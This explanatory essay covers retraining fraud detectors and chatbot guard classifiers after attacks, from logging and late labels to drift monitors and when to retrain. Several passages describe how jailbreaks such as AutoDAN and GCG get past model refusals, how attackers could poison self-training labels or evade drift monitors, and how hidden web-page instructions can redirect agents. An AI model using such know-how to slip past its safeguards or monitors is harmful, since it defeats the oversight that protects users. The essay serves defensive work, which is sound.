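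Some operators keep only a sample of their logs to save money. Suppose the gift-card thief makes 40 purchases and the bank keeps a random 1 percent of records. The chance that it keeps none of the 40 is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. Keeping every high-scoring payment and sampling the rest wouldn't help, because the thief's payments had low scores. It is safer to keep everything until most disputes have arrived, then keep only a sample of the undisputed payments.

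### Features that leak the future

Logged feature values are enough to retrain a model on its existing features, but not on a feature that an engineer invents after an attack, because nobody computed it at the time.

Abnormal Security, now called Abnormal AI, protects companies from email attacks and constantly faces the problem that old examples lack the latest features. Attacks can be as rare as one in 10 million messages, so the company must keep these examples. Its *Re-Scoring an ML Detection Engine on Past Attacks* (2021) describes Golden Labels, a collection of all the company's labelled messages, which a program rebuilds every day with the newest code and models.

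One of the company's examples is a feature that counts the emails from a sender over the past 30 days. Suppose a criminal sends a fraudulent invoice from a new address on 1 March. The live system finds a count of zero, which is suspicious. By 20 March the address has sent 400 messages. If engineers rebuild the feature that day with the current count, the first attack seems to come from a familiar sender, and the model learns from the wrong count.

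The error can also make a model look better than it is. For example, if a feature that counts fraud reports against a sender is rebuilt after an attack, the count includes the report of that attack. The model then does well in tests but fails in production, where the report doesn't exist yet.

The remedy is to run new code on old data, which Abnormal Security calls time travel. *Re-Scoring an ML Detection Engine on Past Attacks, Part 2* (2021) describes a program that counts each sender's emails over the 30 days before every date, then matches each old message to the count for its sender and date. A message from day t gets the count for days t − 30 to t − 1, which excludes the message itself and anything later. The method is somewhat coarse. If an address sends 50 messages in one morning, the rebuilt count for the last one omits the other 49, although the live system might have included them.

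Once engineers have rebuilt the past data in this way, they can run the whole detection system, with its rules and models, over every known attack and measure what share it would catch today. They can also swap one model and see what changes. These tests are a good way to check whether a correction has broken something that used to work. They give weaker evidence of how well the system will catch new attacks, because the collection contains only attacks that somebody recognised, and the models may have trained on some of the same messages.

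Mistakes in this kind of code are easy to miss. Abolfadl wrote tests that replaced all events from a given moment onwards and checked that no earlier feature value changed. Other tests compared the values computed for training with those computed live. The tests exposed three faults that had passed code review. One gave every new account a history of one payment instead of none, another confused money sent with money received, and the third included payments from the same millisecond as the payment being examined.

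Even with a correct cut-off by event time, training can include data the live model did not have if records arrive late. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ByteDance's recommendation systems. A user performs actions 2 to 8, but a network delay holds up actions 4 and 5, so the live model receives only 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. By the time of training, all seven actions are in storage with timestamps before the decision. ByteDance therefore also gives each action an arrival number and excludes those that arrived after the live model last read the user's history. In a two-hour production test, 97 to 100 percent of the rebuilt histories matched what the live model had received, compared with 16 to 25 percent without arrival numbers.

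ByteDance rebuilds histories because one history can contain 100,000 actions, too many to copy into the log for every request. A fraud team with 1,000 numbers per payment can store them instead, and should rebuild only what it didn't record.

### Features that differ between training and serving

A feature can also differ because two programs calculate it differently, a problem engineers call training-serving skew. Suppose the live software counts a card's payments over the previous 60 minutes, while the training software counts them since the start of the clock hour. A thief makes five purchases between 8:30 and 9:00 and a sixth at 9:05. For the sixth, the live count is five and the training count is zero. The model therefore learns that fraud often comes with a count of zero, and may fail to flag a purchase whose high live count is a sign of fraud.

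The usual remedy is to use the same feature code everywhere. Fang Deng (2025) describes in *Abnormal AI Innovation* how the company runs identical code in three systems: the live scorer, a live program that keeps short-term counts, and a batch job that processes three terabytes of email data a day. But the company built the live and batch counting systems separately, and engineers still had to allow for their differences when adding a feature.

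*Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that a live value can be stale even when both paths share code and the training data use only information available at the time of each event. If a batch job updates a count every night, a burst of fraud that begins at nine in the morning won't affect the count until the next day. Training data with up-to-the-minute counts would make the feature look more useful than it is in live use. Engineers can measure such problems with the sample record by recomputing the features for a few thousand logged requests and counting how often the results differ from the values the live model used.

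### Labels that arrive late

Cardholders can take from a week to two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* gives an example, based on Stripe's practice, that leaves a 60-day gap between the last payment used and training, so a model trained at the end of December uses no payments later than October.

A bank under attack can't wait for every dispute to arrive before it retrains, but it must account for the delay. Suppose it retrains on Wednesday night and labels every undisputed payment as legitimate. Many of the thief's purchases from Tuesday haven't been disputed yet, so they are labeled legitimate too, and the model learns to approve the pattern it should block. It would be better to train on payments that an analyst has confirmed as fraud, take legitimate examples from older months, and leave out recent undisputed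 payments.

Malware labels also arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect the majority of threats in two collections of malicious files. Evaluations that ignore such delays overstate a detector's performance. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), a detector appeared to catch 91 percent of malware when it trained on labels that nobody would have had at the time. With only the labels then available, it caught 72 percent at the same false positive rate. The sample record therefore includes the time the outcome became known.

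Accurately dated labels can still arrive too late to help. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from a production system, letting each week's decisions use only outcomes from at least two weeks earlier. A burst of 206 frauds came in week eight, so its labels could not have helped before week ten. A conventional model retrained periodically caught only 9 percentage points more of the burst than one never retrained. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 points more than the never-retrained model, without seeing any labelled examples of the attack. It averaged over a second per payment, so it suits only a small share of traffic. The result comes from one burst, but it suggests that recent behaviour can partly make up for missing labels.

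### Outcomes that blocking hides

Nobody disputes a payment that the bank blocked, so the bank never learns whether it was fraud. As a fraud model improves, it therefore leaves fewer examples of fraud for training the next model. Manapat describes a model that performed much worse after engineers retrained it a year later with the same features and the same amount of data. Criminals had changed their behaviour somewhat, but the main reason was that the first model had been blocking the most recognisable fraud. A model trained on the remaining data will be biased towards the fraud that the earlier model missed.

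Stripe's remedy was to let a small random share of suspicious payments through. In Manapat's illustration, a model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. The company allows 5 percent of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraud. Each allowed payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and got through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent. Without the weighting, the figure would be 4,000 of 14,000, or 29 percent. Each of the 5,000 payments also counts 20 times in retraining.

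Allowing 4,000 probable frauds is expensive, and the company learns little from most of them. Manapat therefore recommends allowing more payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are uncertain, and very few with the highest scores. An allowed payment that had a 20 percent chance of being allowed then counts five times, and one that had a 1 in 1,000 chance counts 1,000 times. A single unusual payment with that much weight can distort the estimate. The company can calculate these weights only if the log contains each payment's chance of being allowed.

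Human review of a random sample avoids deliberately letting fraud through, though an analyst's opinion is less certain than a dispute. Insurers typically investigate the most suspicious claims rather than a random sample, which can give them a wrong picture of fraud, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025). The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for those that look more suspicious. In Abolfadl's simulation, a payment was labelled criminal only if an old set of rules flagged it and an investigator agreed, and 14.5 percent of criminal payments were labelled correctly. Investigators confirmed the more evasive schemes about half as often as the ordinary ones.

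Reviews also take analysts' time. Jie Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated random audits on three public datasets. On one of them, audits justified automating 84.4 percent of decisions, assuming that fraud patterns stayed the same. People still had to review 24.1 percent of all cases: the 15.6 percent that remained manual and another 8.5 percent to check the automated decisions. Too few audits delayed the evidence for automation, and too many took more time than automation saved. Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate unless the operator assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. That assumption is weakest during a new attack.

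The problem is milder in one respect for chatbots, because a reviewer can often judge a refused request from its text without letting the model answer it. This works only if the operator has kept the text.

### Keeping records and deleting them

Privacy is the main argument against keeping everything. Logs of payments and conversations contain sensitive facts about people who did nothing wrong, and a thief who steals the logs gets all of them. Hashing reduces the danger. Sysdig's method gives each customer a consistent code, so analysts can follow patterns without names. But anyone who obtains the secret value it adds before hashing can test guesses about who a customer is.

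Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. But as Abolfadl notes, it also entitles people to meaningful information about fully automated decisions that have legal effects on them, which is hard to provide without a record.

AI companies have reached different compromises. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when customers use its models through their own software. These logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, but approved customers can have their content left out. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* requires data from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform from 9 June 2026. This applies even to business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

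In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks show only across several interactions, while its existing safeguards for customers with zero retention assess each interaction separately. The company is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal. If it works, it could raise an alert without exposing the conversations. It would probably be less useful for retraining, because engineers who can't see the attack must reconstruct it or write their own examples.

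Thirty days would be too short for card fraud, because a dispute might arrive on day 45, when the bank no longer has a record to label. A bank could delete the raw payment details early and keep the feature values longer, but it could then never compute new features for those payments. Anthropic sets retention periods for its consumer products according to suspicion, keeping flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. After the text is deleted, engineers can still use a score to see that an account attracted suspicion, but they can't use it to train a new classifier to recognize the attack. These periods also don't help with attacks that no system flagged, which are often the ones engineers most need to study.

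Deletion has to reach the training data as well. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song et al., 2026) reports that Meta rebuilds its store of users' past activity every day and leaves out deleted accounts and content. Meta stores the older part of each user's history once and logs only which stretch of it the model used, instead of copying the whole history into each training example. One deletion therefore applies to every training example that uses that history, but engineers can no longer reproduce the exact inputs the model used before the deletion.

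Data is hard to remove from a model that has already learned from it. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic excludes it from future training, but the data remains in models already trained on it. An operator that restores the last known good version of a model may therefore bring back the influence of data that people have since deleted.

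## Inspecting suspected attacks and deciding whether to retrain

Once the log is stored, people and slower software can review requests that the serving path has already answered. They look for attacks it missed and try to establish what went wrong. Then a person or a rule determines whether a new model is worth building.

### Slower ways to find an attack

The simplest offline method is to score the same requests again with a larger model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that offline classifiers can be more accurate than live ones because they have more time and computing power, although they can't stop a particular answer. When the offline classifier flags exchanges that the live guard let through, Anthropic learns how often the guard fails and obtains examples of jailbreaks. Exchanges that the guard blocked but the offline classifier clears are probably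 false positives. Both conclusions depend on the larger model being right, and two classifiers trained on similar data may miss the same attack.

An analyst who reads one logged request may see nothing wrong, since a $25 gift card is an ordinary purchase. Clustering, which groups records with similar features, can reveal that 40 different cards paid for gift cards sent to the same three email addresses. The analyst can then read five of those purchases and make a reasonable guess about the other 35. But a shop's promotion can also produce hundreds of nearly identical purchases, so a cluster is only a reason to look closer. Because human review is slow and expensive, it makes sense to reserve it for clusters, borderline scores and customer complaints, plus a small random sample in case the other methods all miss an attack.

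Outsiders find some attacks that the operator doesn't know how to look for. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a bug bounty that paid $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many questions about weapons. A skilled person who spent 50 hours earning the top payment would make $520 an hour. Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

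Anthropic also planned to use the bounty to measure what share of attacks its offline classifiers catch. This can't be measured on ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how many attacks it contains. Bounty hunters' traffic is full of known attacks, so Anthropic could run the classifiers on it and count how many they detected. The result probably overstates the share of real attacks they catch, because bounty hunters, unlike real attackers, have no reason to hide from the offline classifiers.

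### Why most alerts are false

Imagine a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its offline detector has 95 percent recall, meaning that it flags 95 percent of attacks, and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Each day it produces

true alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 concerns a real attack, because the detector wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 and there are 100,000 harmless requests for every attack. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 840 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time staff.

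A second check can leave few enough alerts for analysts to review. If it has 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, it keeps about 90 of the 95 true alerts and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining 190 alerts are real, and two analysts can read them all in a day. But the service misses about ten attacks instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is rarely exactly true. A small model and a large one may both flag a nurse's question about overdoses. If the second check wrongly confirms 20 percent of the first check's false alerts, 2,000 of them remain and only about 4 percent of the remaining alerts are real. The second check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as the account's history or a call to the cardholder, which helps more than running a bigger model on the same text.

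### Telling an attack from drift or broken data

Alerts can also increase because of a bug. If a payment program starts recording amounts in cents instead of dollars, every purchase looks a hundred times larger, and a model retrained on those records will learn the wrong amounts. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that catch many such faults. The software marks incoming data as corrupt if a feature's average or spread moves more than three standard deviations from its normal value, if too many values are missing, or if a feature that usually varies stops changing. It also compares each value with the one before, because scrambled data can keep the same average and spread. The checks don't need labels, so they work immediately. A large attack could also set them off, so an engineer still has to look at the records.

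In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) suggests training a small "shadow" model on recent data and comparing it with the live one. If the shadow model does much better, the world has changed and retraining should help. If both do badly, the fault may lie in the features, the labels or the software that prepares them. This test can mislead during a small attack. A shadow model that has seen only 40 fraudulent gift-card purchases may fail for lack of examples, which would make the attack look like one of these faults.

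No single sign settles the matter, but several together usually narrow it down.

| What to check | Broken data | Ordinary drift | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | Just after a software change | Gradually, or with a holiday or product launch | Often after a period of trial and error |
| Whom it involves | Everyone whose data passes through the faulty step | Broad groups of legitimate users | A few accounts or devices, or one shared technique |
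| Feature values | Missing, stuck or impossible | Plausible but different from last month's | Plausible, and chosen to get a low score |
| First response | Repair the data and don't retrain on it | Wait for the next scheduled run, unless losses are high | Contain it, then consider retraining |

Automatic monitors have trouble with the last column when they have no labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested a set of monitors on a change in fraud patterns that didn't alter the overall distribution of features, and the monitors missed it in all five monitoring windows. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, had far more success with a monitor that uses a safety classifier's internal numbers to estimate how often the classifier's verdicts are wrong. Without any labels, it detected all ten simulated attack campaigns in every run.

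The two findings are compatible because monitoring without labels is good at detecting a large wave of new attacks but poor at detecting theft by a careful attacker. Sandoval and Topcu's campaigns consisted of harmful requests from categories the monitor had not been trained on, and they were not designed to evade it. They were also much larger relative to traffic, typically making up 11.5 percent of it at the first alarm, compared with 0.001 percent for attacks in the base-rate example.

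The choice of statistical test also affects how often a monitor raises false alarms. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), one method raised false alarms on 0 to 1 percent of unchanged data streams, compared with 2 to 9.5 percent for a standard test. No monitor in the study suited every classifier and every kind of change. Attackers can also target the monitor itself, as Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) showed for malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

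Labels give firmer evidence. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people label a small random sample of recent decisions. The software takes the error rate in the sample, adds a margin for chance, and treats the total as an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is too high, the system hands decisions to people and may retrain the model or restore an older one. This works for widespread failures but needs adjusting for rare attacks. A random sample of 1,000 requests from the service with 10 million a day would have only about a 1% chance of containing an attack, so reviewers should take most of their sample from the alerts and clusters.

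### How fast jailbreaks change

If attacks changed slowly enough, scheduled retraining would handle them and emergency runs would be rare. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from internet forums, and most of the rest came from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them.

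In one experiment, a detector trained on human labels from the first month, then left unchanged, missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the next nine months, from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent. A self-trained detector instead labeled each week's new prompts itself and retrained on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the fixed detector caught 95.8 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one caught 99.7 percent. Retraining every week on human labels did no better than self-training. In the final month, the self-trained detector caught 99.7 percent whether it retrained weekly or monthly, while the fixed detector caught 94.5 percent.

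Self-training depended heavily on a good start. When the detector began with one week of human labels instead of a month, it could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At 0.3 percent, it caught these shares of jailbreaks:

| Retraining interval | With human labels | With its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
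| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

The retraining interval hardly mattered when the detector learned from human labels, but when it learned from its own, retraining monthly or less often gained almost nothing. When Piet and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 1 percent, self-training from this weak start was worse than never retraining, with 97.5 percent for weekly runs and 98 percent for no retraining. Operators should therefore probably pay for good labels before paying for more frequent runs.

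The study probably understates how hard the problem is in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine just 76 prompts with different harmful questions, so the same templates kept reaching the detector. Piet and colleagues also simulated the prompts' popularity from votes on the website and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to get wrong labels into the self-training data.

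Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on a completely new kind of jailbreak, so they built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does. For each prompt that drew a harmful answer, a language model removes the original question and leaves the wording around it. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful questions into that wording, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small chatbot. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the wording is probably a jailbreak that works for almost any harmful question.

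At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the monitor caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks but much better on unfamiliar ones. Piet and colleagues tried two attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, in which software searches for text that gets past a model's refusals. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51 percent of the AutoDAN attacks and 79 percent of the GCG attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10 and 14 percent. At 10 million requests a day, a 1 percent false positive rate would produce 100,000 false alerts daily. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to show analysts possible new threats, and doubt that it is accurate enough to trigger retraining automatically.

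### Akamai's two workflows

Akamai responds to detection errors in three stages, which Zilberberg calls trigger, analysis and control. A report of a missed attack or a false positive triggers the response. Akamai then looks for the pattern behind the error (analysis) and changes the live detection (control).

In the manual workflow, a customer looks through traffic in Akamai's control panel and reports a mistake. The report goes into a dataset of labelled examples. Akamai's software computes the necessary features and then evaluates, tunes or retrains the model. If the new version is better, it goes to the live servers.

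The automated workflow handles cases where software can recognise mistakes with high confidence, such as on pages where visitors submit a username. It first tests Akamai's existing models on recent attack traffic and trains a new one only if none of them does well enough. It then deploys the better model to the affected customer's account.

Checking the existing models before retraining is a sensible step that many descriptions of retraining leave out. A model built for one customer may already recognise an attack that is new to another, and trying it should take much less time than training and testing a replacement. Zilberberg mentions only attack traffic, but a model that catches every recent attack may also block the second customer's legitimate visitors, so the test should include ordinary traffic too.

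Akamai has published no measured results for either workflow. Zilberberg calls the approach highly effective but does not report detection rates, response times or how often an existing model is good enough. The nearest evidence comes from Sandoval and Topcu, who also first tried a remedy short of full retraining. After an alarm, people labelled some recent traffic, and software used the labels to update a small layer that corrects the safety classifier's outputs. This restored performance in 79 of 100 simulated episodes within a fixed labelling budget, and in 87 when labelling was limited only by the available data. The remaining episodes would have required retraining the classifier itself. If real attacks are similar, operators can handle most alarms without a new main model.

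Automatic pipelines can easily skip the analysis stage. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, Brower-Sinning criticises pipelines that fit the old model to new data without analysing why it failed. She proposes a step between the signal to retrain and the training run, in which software compares the old and new data, finds where the model went wrong, and selects what to train on. In the gift-card fraud, the model may have no feature that counts how many cards have paid for deliveries to the same email address. Retraining it on the same features might improve it very little, however many examples the bank has.

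### A rule for deciding

Suppose the analysts have confirmed an attack and the existing models don't stop it. The operator can retrain now or wait for the next scheduled run. Retraining now is worthwhile if

n·c·(s0 − s1)·D > C + F·f·D

The left side is the loss that the new model prevents, and the right side is its cost. Here n is the number of attack attempts per day, and c is the cost of each successful attack. The attack success rate is s0 with the current model and s1 with the corrected one. D is the number of days until the next scheduled run. On the right, C is the cost of the extra run, F is the number of additional false positives per day, and f is the cost of each.

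Suppose a bank faces 200 attempts a day, loses $50 on each success, and expects retraining to reduce the success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. The next scheduled run is a week away, so retraining now would prevent 200 × 50 × 0.09 × 7 = $6,300 in losses. The run costs $2,000, and the new model produces 300 more false positives a day. If each false positive costs $1, the total cost is 2,000 + 300 × 1 × 7 = $4,100, and the bank should retrain now. If each costs $3, the total is $8,300, and the bank should wait. Retraining now breaks even when a false positive costs about $2.05.

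The new model prevents $900 of fraud a day. If each false positive costs $3, the false positives also cost $900 a day, so the bank would never recover the $2,000 cost of the retraining run, however far off the next scheduled run was. It would need a more precise correction. If each false positive costs $1, the bank gains $600 a day and recovers the $2,000 in three and a third days. In that case, if it confirms an attack two days before the next scheduled run, it can wait for that run.

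The formula does not include the delay before the new model goes live. If building, testing and releasing it take two days, only five useful days remain. The bank then prevents $4,500 in losses at a cost of $3,500, which reduces the gain from retraining from $2,200 to $1,000.

Containment also changes the calculation. If a one-time code has already cut the attack's success rate to 3 percent, a new model that lowers it to 1 percent prevents only $1,400 in losses in a week, which is too little to justify retraining. But the code may also drive away $400 in honest purchases a day, and the new model would let the bank remove the code. Keeping those purchases adds $2,800 over the week and brings the total benefit to $4,200, slightly more than retraining costs.

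Often nobody is sure that the attack is real or will continue. If the bank puts the probability at p, the expected benefit of retraining is p × $6,300. At $1 per false positive, retraining costs $4,100, so it is worthwhile when p exceeds 4,100/6,300, or 65 percent. This is essentially Katz's rule, which is to retrain when the probability of a real change exceeds the cost of retraining unnecessarily divided by the cost of failing to retrain. Katz also recommends doubling and halving each estimate to see whether the decision changes. Here, halving the number of attempts reduces the benefit to $3,150 and reverses the decision, so the bank should count the attempts more carefully before it acts.

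Nobody can put a credible dollar value on a chatbot answering one dangerous request. Anthropic instead bases its response to a jailbreak on four factors: how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works across questions without making the answers worse, how much effort the remedy takes, and how the remedy affects legitimate users. These factors correspond roughly to the terms of the formula but are not measured in dollars. Operators still need to count false positives. In one of Anthropic's tests, a quick correction raised the share of graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. A service that received 10,000 such questions a day would wrongly block 360 more of them.

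### Research on when to retrain

The formula looks at a single decision, but an operator makes such decisions repeatedly, and retraining this week affects whether it is worth retraining next week. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the cost of all errors and all retraining runs over a whole period. They measure the cost of one run as α, where α = 1 means that a run costs as much as getting every prediction wrong for one time step. If a model trained one step later improves or worsens the error rate by at most L, the best schedule over T steps contains no more than

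T − √(α/L)

runs. For T = 12 weeks, α = 1 and L = 0.01, the limit is 12 − 10 = 2 runs. An operator can use this to rule out frequent retraining before collecting much data.

Regol and colleagues also built a program that forecasts how well current and future models will perform, with a range of uncertainty, and retrains when the forecasts suggest that doing so would lower the overall cost. It had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets and was a close second on the other. On a dataset of electricity prices, the ideal schedule averaged 5.6 retraining runs when the cost of retraining was low and none when it was high, while the program averaged 2.5 and 0.1. ADWIN, a standard drift detector, averaged one run in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost.

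*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that, for models that don't learn between retrainings, retraining on a fixed schedule beat retraining in response to alarms after both sudden and gradual changes in the data. In its 3,933 simulated runs, each policy had a fixed limit on how many times it could retrain, and every new model took time to train and release. After a sudden change in the synthetic data, the fixed schedule achieved 70.3 percent accuracy, compared with 61.8 percent for an alarm based on error rates and 61.4 percent for ADWIN. Alarms did slightly better only when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, and that difference could have been due to chance.

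The alarms performed poorly mainly because they went off at the wrong time. Error-rate alarms used 66 to 77 percent of their budget before the data changed, while ADWIN often missed gradual changes. On real card payments, of which only 3.5 percent were fraudulent, ADWIN used its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings.

These results are evidence against letting raw alarms start a training run. They are weaker evidence about on-demand retraining after an analyst has confirmed an attack, which Dasari did not test. The simulations used a simple model, assumed that correct labels arrived immediately, and included no opponent who reacted to the new model. Late labels would probably hurt the alarms most. Dasari left combining a regular schedule with extra runs to future work.

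Sadeghian and colleagues' system retrains only if a drift detector reports a change, labels have arrived for at least 70 percent of the training period, and the live model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector reports a change but another condition fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. They compared this policy with six others on 13 data streams and expected it to do best everywhere, but it did not. When retraining was cheap, policies that retrained frequently did better. When retraining was more expensive, the policy beat three simpler ones at once on four streams, and only within a certain range of costs. It did reduce unnecessary retraining, since it retrained before any real change only one-eighth to one-third as often as a system that retrained after every alarm.

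Card disputes arrive so late that a bank could rarely meet the condition about labels during an attack. It would have to relax the condition and rely on payments its analysts had confirmed.

Another approach is to learn the policy for when to retrain. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes software that repeatedly chooses between waiting and retraining while labels arrive late. A cautious version did better than fixed thresholds and fixed schedules, including a schedule that retrained equally often, so its advantage over that schedule must have come from choosing better moments. But such a policy needs past episodes to learn from, and most operators have seen few serious attacks.

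### Cooldowns, budgets and approval

A cooldown is a minimum time between retraining runs. Without one, a burst of alerts can start several runs before anyone has seen whether the first one helped. In Dasari's experiments, slow training accidentally acted as a cooldown because each run blocked the next. With fast training, the error-rate alarm started an average of 11.7 runs before a sudden change and none after it. With slow training, it started 3.7 before the change and 4.2 after it. Accuracy after the change was 49.3 percent with fast training and 71.7 percent with slow training, but the delay helped only because the alarm was too sensitive.

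A fixed retraining schedule loses runs when each run takes longer than the interval between them. When a run was due every 500 steps but took 520 steps to train and release, the system skipped every other run and made only about ten of the 20 budgeted. An operator should check that a run can finish before the next one is due.

A cooldown is risky because a second attack may arrive during it. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore use different rules depending on why the last new model failed. If the data were corrupt, retraining must wait until 200 consecutive records pass the checks or a long time limit expires. If the new model was worse than the old one, the wait is shorter, and an emergency can end it early if accuracy has fallen much further than usual, enough labels have arrived, and the data are clean. The evidence for separate rules is weak. The planned test showed no benefit. A later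 test showed that they let retraining resume where a single cooldown did not, but it was designed after the first results were known.

Training hardware, labelling and analysts' time are all limited, so a positive result from the formula may not be enough to justify retraining. If the bank has capacity for only one extra run this week and faces two attacks, with net benefits of $2,200 and $5,000 from retraining, it should address the one with the $5,000 benefit. It would be better still if it could correct both in one run and pay the fixed cost once. Lamaakal and colleagues set a separate budget for labels and minimum intervals for retraining and for restoring an older model.

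Retraining on less data saves money, but it can produce a slightly worse detector than not retraining at all. When Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector each week on only the half of the data it was least sure about, it caught 97.8 percent of jailbreaks at a 1 percent false positive rate. It caught 98 percent when it was never retrained and 99.8 percent when it was retrained on all the data.

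The formula can estimate the cost of waiting for human approval. At $1 per false positive, the bank gains $600 a day from the corrected model, so waiting four hours for a manager costs $100. An unnecessary run costs $4,100. Approval is therefore worthwhile if the manager stops a bad run in more than about one of every 41 requests. A request that waits from Friday evening to Monday morning costs about $1,500, so the bank would need someone on call to avoid that delay.

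Automatic approval of retraining is easier to justify when the labels are nearly certain, the new model affects only one customer, and the old model can be restored immediately. Akamai's username pages may meet all these conditions, although an attacker who learned what triggers retraining could try to set it off. A bank-wide fraud model or a chatbot's guard classifier affects far more people, so a person should examine real examples of the attack and the estimates behind the decision before approving retraining. A reviewer who sees only an "approve" button will delay the process without catching many mistakes.

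## Building a correction from a few attack examples

When the bank's analyst triggers a retraining run, the offline path has perhaps 40 confirmed fraudulent gift-card purchases to learn from. A chatbot's operator may have a single jailbreak that a bounty hunter sent in. Engineers must first decide which part of the system to change, then turn those few examples into enough training data to stop the attacker's next variation as well as the last one.

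### Choosing what to change

Moving the final threshold is the easiest change, but it could not have stopped the low-scoring gift-card purchases. To catch attacks like those, engineers have to change the parameters of either the main model or a guard classifier. A bank can rarely choose between the two, because its fraud model serves as both.

For chatbots, most researchers favour changing the guard rather than the main model. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that retraining the main model for safety takes a lot of computing power and can make it less creative. Its guard has only 137 million parameters. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety training applied to one language model can't be transferred to another, whereas one guard can protect several models.

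The case for changing the main model is strongest for AI agents. An instruction to forward an email is an attack if a stranger hid it in a web page but normal if the user typed it, so a guard needs the user's request to classify the instruction correctly. A guard also usually has to stop the task, while a retrained agent can ignore the hidden instruction and finish it.

The costs below are rough estimates for a small guard and a large main model.

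| What changes | Data needed | Cost | Risk to earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A labelled sample | Minutes | Nothing is forgotten, but one kind of error increases |
| Small add-on to the guard | New examples, plus some old ones | Minutes to hours | Moderate, and engineers can remove the add-on |
| Guard, trained further from its current version | New examples, plus a good sample of old ones | Hours | High if the old sample is thin, and faults carry over to later versions |
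| Guard, retrained from its base model | New examples, plus everything kept from earlier rounds | Hours to a day | Low for anything the data covers |
| Main model | Many attacks, mixed into its ordinary training tasks | Days to weeks, plus broad testing | Highest, since every use of the model may change |

The add-on is usually a low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table W, with d rows and d columns, as it is. It trains two much thinner tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, and adds their product to the original:

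new table = W + B·A

If d is 4,096 and r is 8, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Training only B and A takes less memory than training W and tends to disturb the model less. Engineers can also undo the correction by removing B and A.

Yang and colleagues used LoRA to update their guard on one new kind of jailbreak after another. The guard reached its best defence rate after a median of two updates, although the slowest case took 38. They also measured its F1 on familiar prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks (precision):

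F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The guard's median F1 was 85 percent after the final updates and had varied by only 0.4 points over the sequence of updates, so there was very little forgetting.

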